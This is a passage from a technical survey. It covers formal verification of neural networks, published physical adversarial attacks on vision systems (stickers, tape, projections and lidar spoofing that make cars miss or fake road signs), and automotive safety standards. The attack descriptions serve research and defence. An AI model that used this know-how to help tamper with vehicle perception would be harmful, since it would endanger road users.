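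Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

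Larger perturbation budgets make the search much slower. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to rule out an error within a distance of 0.01 and four hours to rule one out within 0.1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods had worked on networks of up to about 100,000 units, but only when training had restricted what the networks could learn.

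### Interval bound propagation

A faster method gives up exactness. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. An invented network has two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.57

For the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.57 = 0.23, and a positive score means the correct label. This is the calculation for two ℓ∞ budgets:

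| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| lowest possible score | 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.57 = 0.03 | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.17 |

The calculation certifies the smaller budget but not the larger one, even though no attack within 0.1 would succeed. It combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur together because h₁ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. The true minimum is 0.03. In a deep network, this slack can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

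The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so Gowal and colleagues could use it during training. They added a penalty for errors on the worst scores the intervals allowed, and gradually increased the perturbation size. Training this way made even these crude bounds tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, certified accuracy rose from about 22%, the previous best, to 32%.

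### Lines and splits

α,β-CROWN, the leading verification tool, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so it keeps track of how the units depend on the same inputs. In the example with ε = 0.1, the input to h₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Over that range, h₂ is never above the line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Putting the line in place of h₂ gives

score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.645

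which is lowest at (0.4, 0.3), where it equals −0.02. That is much closer to the truth than −0.17, but still not a proof. The tool then splits on h₂:

- If h₂ is off, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.13.
- If h₂ is on, the score is 2x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.03.

Both are positive, so the input is certified. This procedure, called branch and bound, needs far fewer splits than full enumeration because good bounds settle most cases early. The α in the name refers to adjusting the slopes of the lines to get the best bound, and the β to using the condition behind each split. In the "off" case, the condition is that x₁ can't exceed x₂, and using it raises the lowest score from 0.13 to 0.23.

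### The 2026 competition

Verification tools compete every year on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

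The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems. For each problem, α,β-CROWN either proved the property, found a counterexample, or did neither in the time allowed.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
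| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu properties that had once taken days to verify now took less than two minutes each. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but the results on it are less impressive than that size suggests, because some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet figures aren't certified accuracies, because the suppliers had removed images that were easy to verify.

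Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The suppliers of those problems had filtered out most images with counterexamples, so few of them could reveal a false proof. ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

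### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method doesn't look inside the network at all. It makes many copies of an image, adds different bell-curve noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an ℓ2 size below

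R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

With two classes, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same relationship Ford and colleagues used for linear classifiers. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee applies to the vote of any classifier, including a decision tree.

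Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8σ. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier declined to answer on 12% of photographs, and an attacker can make it decline more often.

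*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If a score f(x) can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/K can change its sign. The usual estimate of K is the product of the layers' individual limits, so ten layers that could each double a distance would give 1,024. LipNeXt's layers preserve or shrink distances, so K stays at 1. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

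### Certified and clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet rows below come from the 2026 competition report, which describes the networks in those rows as state of the art. The ImageNet rows are Cohen and colleagues' results from 2019.

| Images | Budget | Proof | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | branch and bound | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | branch and bound | 57.19% | 35.49% |
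| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | branch and bound | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | smoothing | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | smoothing | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | smoothing | 44% | 12% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified figure. The verifier left only 1.34% of test images undecided for the certified network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 37%, and weak proofs don't explain the gap. Training a network to be easy to verify made it considerably less accurate, though the adversarially trained network was also trained on far more images.

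At 2/255, verification time matters more. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. For the wider network, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so that network may still be the more robust of the two.

### Stickers, camera movement and fog

Critics can fairly object that these budgets poorly reflect how images change outside the laboratory. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. A sticker can turn a white pixel black, and fog changes the whole picture by much more than 3%.

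Certificates for patches count the votes an attacker could change, instead of measuring the distance between the original and altered images. Suppose a classifier cuts an image 32 pixels wide into 32 overlapping vertical bands, each 4 pixels wide, with the last ones wrapping round to the other side. It labels each band separately and chooses the label with the most votes. A sticker 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. If "stop" wins by 26 votes to 6, the sticker can at worst reduce the result to 18 to 14, so the label stays "stop" whatever the sticker shows and wherever it is placed. However, each vote is less accurate because it relies on a thin strip of the image. The proof also needs a limit on the width and number of stickers.

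*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that cover regions other than a ball, and several negative results about the method.

Geometric changes are harder because moving a camera alters nearly every pixel. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, a verifier must determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for 6. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The problems also allow each pixel to vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so they include many images that no camera would produce.

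Another approach puts a generative network, which produces images from a few numbers, in front of the classifier. The verifier then checks ranges of those numbers instead of ranges of pixel values. In one set of problems, the generator slants handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 cases and refuted the other 8. A generator could also produce fog, but the proof would cover only the fog that the generator can produce.

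### Aircraft and vehicle perception

ACAS Xu, the best-known aviation example, receives distances and angles that other equipment has already calculated, so it isn't a perception system. A network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images is closer to one. To verify it, researchers attached a generator that draws the runway view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The verification tool α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties. These properties require the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler model, which an engineer can then analyse, but they don't require the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

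Results for road scenes are mixed. One set of problems tests whether a network's estimate of the distance to a vehicle ahead stays near the true value in generated pictures. The tool α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. Another set uses traffic-sign networks that store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save energy. These networks label up to 96.45% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of their 45 properties.

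Object detectors need a different kind of certificate because they return many boxes instead of one label. The competition includes a cut-down version of the well-known detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties, but each requires only that at least one box still reports the right object. A car that brakes for objects also needs the box in the right place and no false boxes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the limit on how fast scores can change to networks that label every pixel. Certificates for these networks would give more information about where an object is. The competition also includes a more realistically sized network from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, with 1.2 million input values, about as many as a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples to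 all six of its properties.

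## Physical attacks on cameras and vehicles since 2016

An attacker standing by the road can change only the scene, not the pixel values in a car's camera image. The camera then records the change at whatever distance, angle and lighting occur during the drive. In early 2016, nobody knew whether pixel changes too small to see would survive even printing.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a standard classifier. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, held roughly straight on in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped each image out of the photograph and gave it to the classifier.

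The table shows results for an ℓ∞ budget of 16 steps out of 255, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack. The last column covers only images that the alteration made the classifier get wrong, and gives the share that it got right again after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of the printouts | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
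| several small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| several steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, the classifier labelled 71% to 80% of the photographed originals correctly. The attack that fooled the classifier most often with digital files fooled it least often after the images were printed and photographed. Repeated steps find finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values, and printing and photographing destroy those patterns. Even when Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the third attack had made the classifier mislabel with high confidence, printing and photographing undid 87.5% of the attacks.

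The changes in the earlier test were not designed to survive being printed and photographed, so a determined attacker could expect to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with a newer phone. Ordinary FGSM and PGD changes did not survive printing, but attacks that computed the loss from the classifier's output on the photographed printout often cut accuracy to zero, with budgets of only 2 to 16 steps.

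### Spectacle frames

Also in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition with patterned spectacle frames. Adversarial attacks usually make small changes across the whole image, but this one could change only the pixels on the frames, by any amount. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). The researchers printed the pattern on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to real frames.

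A wearer moves, so the pattern had to work on a set of photographs of that person. Sharif and colleagues also favoured smooth patterns and penalised colours the printer couldn't reproduce. The penalty for a colour is the product of its distances from every printable colour, so it is zero for printable colours and small for colours close to them.

The first three authors wore the frames to test networks trained to recognise them and various celebrities. Each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation succeeded less consistently. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and a woman passed as a male colleague in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

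Other attacks have used light instead of paper. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes one that projected light onto faces and fooled two open-source recognition systems and a commercial one in tests with 50 people. A face in front of an access-control camera is an easier target than a road sign, because the face's distance and lighting barely change, while a sign grows from a few pixels to hundreds as a car approaches.

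### One pattern for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with changing views by including them in the optimisation. Let t be one way of viewing an object, with a particular distance, rotation, lighting and amount of camera noise. The attacker looks for an altered object x′ that maximises the average, over many random t, of

log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

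The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original x, as seen by the camera. The attacker averages the gradients over many random rendered views of the object, as in the attacks on randomised defences, then adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process.

This invented example shows the effect. The figures are the probability that a classifier assigns to "stop" for two sticker patterns.

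| Pattern | At 5 m | At 15 m | At 30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 85% | 93% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 25% | 30% |

An attacker who works from a single photograph taken at 5 metres picks A, which fails at other distances. Averaging over distances favours B, which is never as effective as A is at 5 metres but could cause a misclassification at every distance.

Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a shell pattern designed to make the Inception v3 classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and a turtle twice. It labeled a baseball with a similar pattern as espresso, the intended label, in 59 of 100 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Fooling the classifier from more viewpoints requires a larger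 change, so these patterns are visible, unlike those added to digital images.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the method to road signs. They used real photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated views, because simulation may miss physical effects. They confined the changes to the sign. To place the stickers, they first computed changes across the whole sign under an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the most vulnerable places. They then recomputed the pattern for black and white stickers in those places, shaped to look like graffiti.

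Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small network that recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. It classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 fixed positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. They then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone and testing every tenth frame. The network did so again in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second network, trained mainly on German signs, the attack's success rates were 80% from fixed positions and 87.5% from the car.

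In all these tests, a person cropped the sign out of each image before the network classified it, but a car has to find the sign itself. With rougher, partly random crops, the first network still misclassified the sign 90% of the time, but it gave the intended label only 70% of the time.

### The argument over detectors

Some researchers doubted that any of this would matter to a car. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported tests on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed them from two distances. This is how often YOLO found the signs:

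| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At the greater distance, the attacks had no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a narrow range and would read it correctly in most frames. Their evidence was weaker than their title suggested, because at 1.5 metres YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, leaving few correct detections for the attacks to disrupt, and none of the patterns had been optimised for more than one view. One attack on a separate sign classifier even became more effective with distance.

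Lu, Sibai and colleagues made a more persuasive case in their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' own images and videos, and both found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. When a classifier receives a tight crop shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the pattern always appears in nearly the same place and at the same size. A detector draws its own boxes, which are never quite accurate, and can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

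Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues responded within months in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They added random positions, sizes and perspectives to the optimisation and changed the attack's goal to lowering the highest "stop sign" probability among all the boxes a detector proposes. YOLO v2 proposes 1,805 boxes, five in each of the image's 361 cells. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign in videos taken from up to 30 feet away.

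| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| the same poster, made for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Three of the four doubters, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had meanwhile fooled detectors themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed patterns from videos filmed while approaching stop signs. Small changes were enough to fool a detector in a single image, but a pattern that worked throughout a video had to alter the sign drastically. They printed three such patterns and drove past them. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, the most extreme, fooled it more often, though they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

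Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks that existed in mid-2017, but detectors did not prove to be the lasting obstacle they had hoped for. Neither side had yet tested a production car.

### Lane markings, tape, projectors and lasers

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot treated them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, McAfee researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in Teslas from 2016 read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car. The same year, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems also reacted to projected images of signs and to a sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement.

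An attacker can project a stop sign without computing gradients, because the image looks like a stop sign to people too. The car wrongly treats the projection as a real object. The attack would work on any recogniser that relied on appearance alone, whether or not it used a deep network.

Lidar can be attacked differently because it measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker can fire pulses at the sensor to create false points or overwrite real ones. Early demonstrations took place in controlled conditions. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, researchers from Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, reported attacks on a vehicle moving at 60 km/h and from distances of up to 110 metres, using equipment that tracked the sensor and aimed automatically. These results answer the objection that nobody could hit a moving lidar, but the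 method requires far more equipment than attacks that use tape.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

These product tests covered few vehicles, and it was unclear how far their results applied to others. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), using four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

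Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from detectors other than the ones they were designed for. These were RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018); and FTE, whose developers had reported success against one unnamed car in 2022. No code was public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with help from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better.

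Since the cars' software is secret, these were black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues made a version of each pattern against each of two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns per sign. They put the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, started about 50 metres away, and drove past at 5 mph, three times per pattern. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The speed limit test used the moment of passing because these cars display a new limit only once it applies.

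| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign after it vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on every run and the other 28 failed on every run, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The signs had just been put up, so the cars couldn't have relied on map data for them.

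The RP2 stickers made with Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 all three times, although the original attack had transferred to another academic detector only 18.9% of the time. At least one car on sale was therefore easier to fool than the research models. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the car's manufacturer.

The two averages measure slightly different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. The 6.67% also depends on the mix of tests, since the rate was 2 out of 12 for stop signs and 0 out of 18 for speed limit signs. Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous, because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, and they tested only one model from each of four.

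### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed that once C2 had detected a stop sign, it displayed the sign until the car had passed it. To find out why, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars behaved every time as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking retains a lost object for at most about three seconds. The three cars had stored the sign's type and location, and kept them until they had driven past. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

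For an attacker trying to hide a sign, such a memory is a serious obstacle. If the car recognises the sign even once on the way, it stores it, and later success comes too late. Someone faking a sign has the opposite experience, because a single false detection goes into the memory and stays there. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect and store a sign, and the attack works at the j-th chance with probability fⱼ. Then

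chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Here are both for attacks that work equally well at every chance:

| Chances to detect | Hiding, 50% each | Faking, 50% each | Hiding, 90% each | Faking, 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 81% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 25% | over 99.9% |

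An attack's success rate on individual frames is a model-level result, while its success rate on what the car finally displays is a system-level result. If the car displays any sign it detects in at least one of five frames, a pattern that fools the model in half of all frames will almost never hide a real sign, because it would have to fool all five, but it will almost always make the car display a fake one.

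The last row of the table also affects how to interpret the car-park test. If a car needs one second to store a sign that it can see for the last 30 metres, it gets about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. Driving slowly was safer, but it made the signs harder to hide than they would be in traffic, so the 28 failures may overstate how well these cars would resist the same stickers on a real road.

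Memory can't fully explain the failures, because all six attacks on C1 also failed and C1 showed no sign of having a memory. The attack patterns may not have transferred to its software.

### Published attacks, recalculated

Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks again and filmed them outdoors, against academic detectors whose frame-by-frame output they could record. They measured success in each 5-metre range up to 30 metres and used the product formula to estimate what a car that remembers what it has detected would do at 25 to 35 mph. The transfer columns are averages over six other detectors.

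| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, system | Transfer, frames | Transfer, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with full knowledge of the detector, two of the three attacks would rarely hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has recognised, because their success varies widely with distance. RP2 fooled practically every frame beyond 20 metres but only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, where a car could still recognise the sign and store it. SIB's success rate was at least 56.6% at every distance, and SIB kept about half of its success against a car with memory.

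These system-level estimates depend on how long a car must see a sign before storing it. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if storing takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formula also treats each chance as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19. This would make hiding a sign somewhat easier than the formula suggests and faking one somewhat harder.

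The ranking of attacks also changes at the system level. In white-box tests, the hiding version of SIB fooled about three times as many frames as the faking version, but the faking version had the higher system-level success rate, at 87.6% against 45.1%. In transfer tests, the system-level rates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. Faking is so much easier that refinements make little difference. Combining a long-range pattern with a short-range one raised the share of frames fooled by 22 percentage points, but the estimated system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

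The same reasoning applies to defences. A defence against a hiding attack succeeds if it restores a single detection, whereas a defence against fakes has to work every time. For misread signs like McAfee's, the outcome would depend on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one. If it does, a car that misreads a speed limit from far away can still correct the error close up.

### Attacks since the commercial tests

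Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four cars, so the prediction that fakes would work much better on those cars is still based on the formula. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier study, use an image generator to design objects that look harmless to people but that sign-recognition models classify as real signs. They argue that earlier fakes either fitted one surrogate model too closely or failed on unfamiliar types of sign. Their method succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles, lighting and signs. If each attempt independently succeeded that often, two attempts would put a false sign in a car's memory 97% of the time.

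Other recent work still measures success on academic models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts patches along the edge of a sign and tests them on GTSRB-CNN, the German-sign network that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked eight years earlier. The success rate was stable across viewing angles but fell with distance, partly because the signs were on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) finds that turning a stop sign into a speed limit, the error that made Eykholt's stickers famous, is the hardest of the changes tested, probably because the two signs look so different.

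## How safety standards treat robustness failures, 2011–2026

Engineers treat a sticker that hides a stop sign from a car differently depending on the standard they apply. One standard covers faults, another covers designs that work as intended but not well enough, and a third covers attacks.

### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety. This means protection against hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example when a programming mistake sets off an airbag. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They combine a possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result for severity, exposure and controllability. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*,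 list these classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | very low probability | simple to control |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | low probability | normally controllable |
| 3 | life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | medium probability | difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | high probability | – |

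The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard gives the combinations in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total is QM, for "quality management", which means the standard adds no safety requirements to ordinary quality control. Unintended airbag deployment is an ASIL D hazard, and the failure of both rear lights is an ASIL A hazard. A higher level requires more rigorous development and more independent checking.

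In ISO 26262, exposure refers to how often a vehicle is in a driving situation where a fault would be dangerous. It does not include the probability of the fault itself. For a steering failure on a wet motorway, exposure depends on how often people drive on wet motorways. The standard's guidance rates a situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time as E4 and one that takes up less than 1% as E2. The term is easy to misunderstand. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), for example, describes it as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard.

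### When nothing has broken

Salay and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard ties hazards to "malfunctioning behaviour". When a network reads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, however, no part has failed and the code runs as designed. The standard also assumes that engineers can write a full specification and check the software against it. Nobody can write down which pixel values make a pedestrian, so developers use a training set instead, and it leaves out most of what a car will see. About 40% of the techniques that ISO 26262 recommends for individual software units did not apply to machine learning.

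Ordinary software also produces wrong outputs, so Salay and colleagues did not regard them as a new kind of failure. HARA can therefore still begin with "the car fails to stop", whatever the cause. The difficulty comes later, when engineers must show that the software won't cause that failure. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapting some and adding new ones where they found gaps. They still described the understanding of safe machine learning as in its infancy.

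These objections apply to shallow models as well as deep networks. A support vector machine, for example, also learns from examples instead of a specification. A small decision tree is easier to defend, because an engineer can read every rule it contains, but a forest of 1,000 trees loses most of that advantage.

### Functional insufficiency

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design has shortcomings, called functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition exposes it. If a camera can't see an obstacle against a low sun, its limited brightness range is the insufficiency and the sun is the triggering condition. For a sign-reading network, the insufficiency might be its reliance on fragile patterns, and the triggering condition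 might be graffiti.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. These examples are invented:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a clean stop sign in daylight | a pattern of graffiti that made the car miss the sign in a test |
| Unknown | an odd camera angle that nobody tested but the car handles | a mixture of dirt and shadow that hides the sign and that nobody has tried |

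Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that verification concentrates on the known unsafe scenarios and validation on the unknown ones. Engineers look for the unknown ones with simulation and long test drives. Hodge and colleagues had language models on a laptop propose difficult scenarios, run them in a simulator, and use the results to choose the next ones. Adversarial attacks on images similarly search for inputs that make the system fail. Once engineers find such an input, it becomes a known unsafe scenario.

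ISO 21448 treats exposure differently from ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, engineers screen hazards mainly by severity and controllability, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). They drop a hazard if people can generally control it or if it does no harm, but not simply because the situation is rare.

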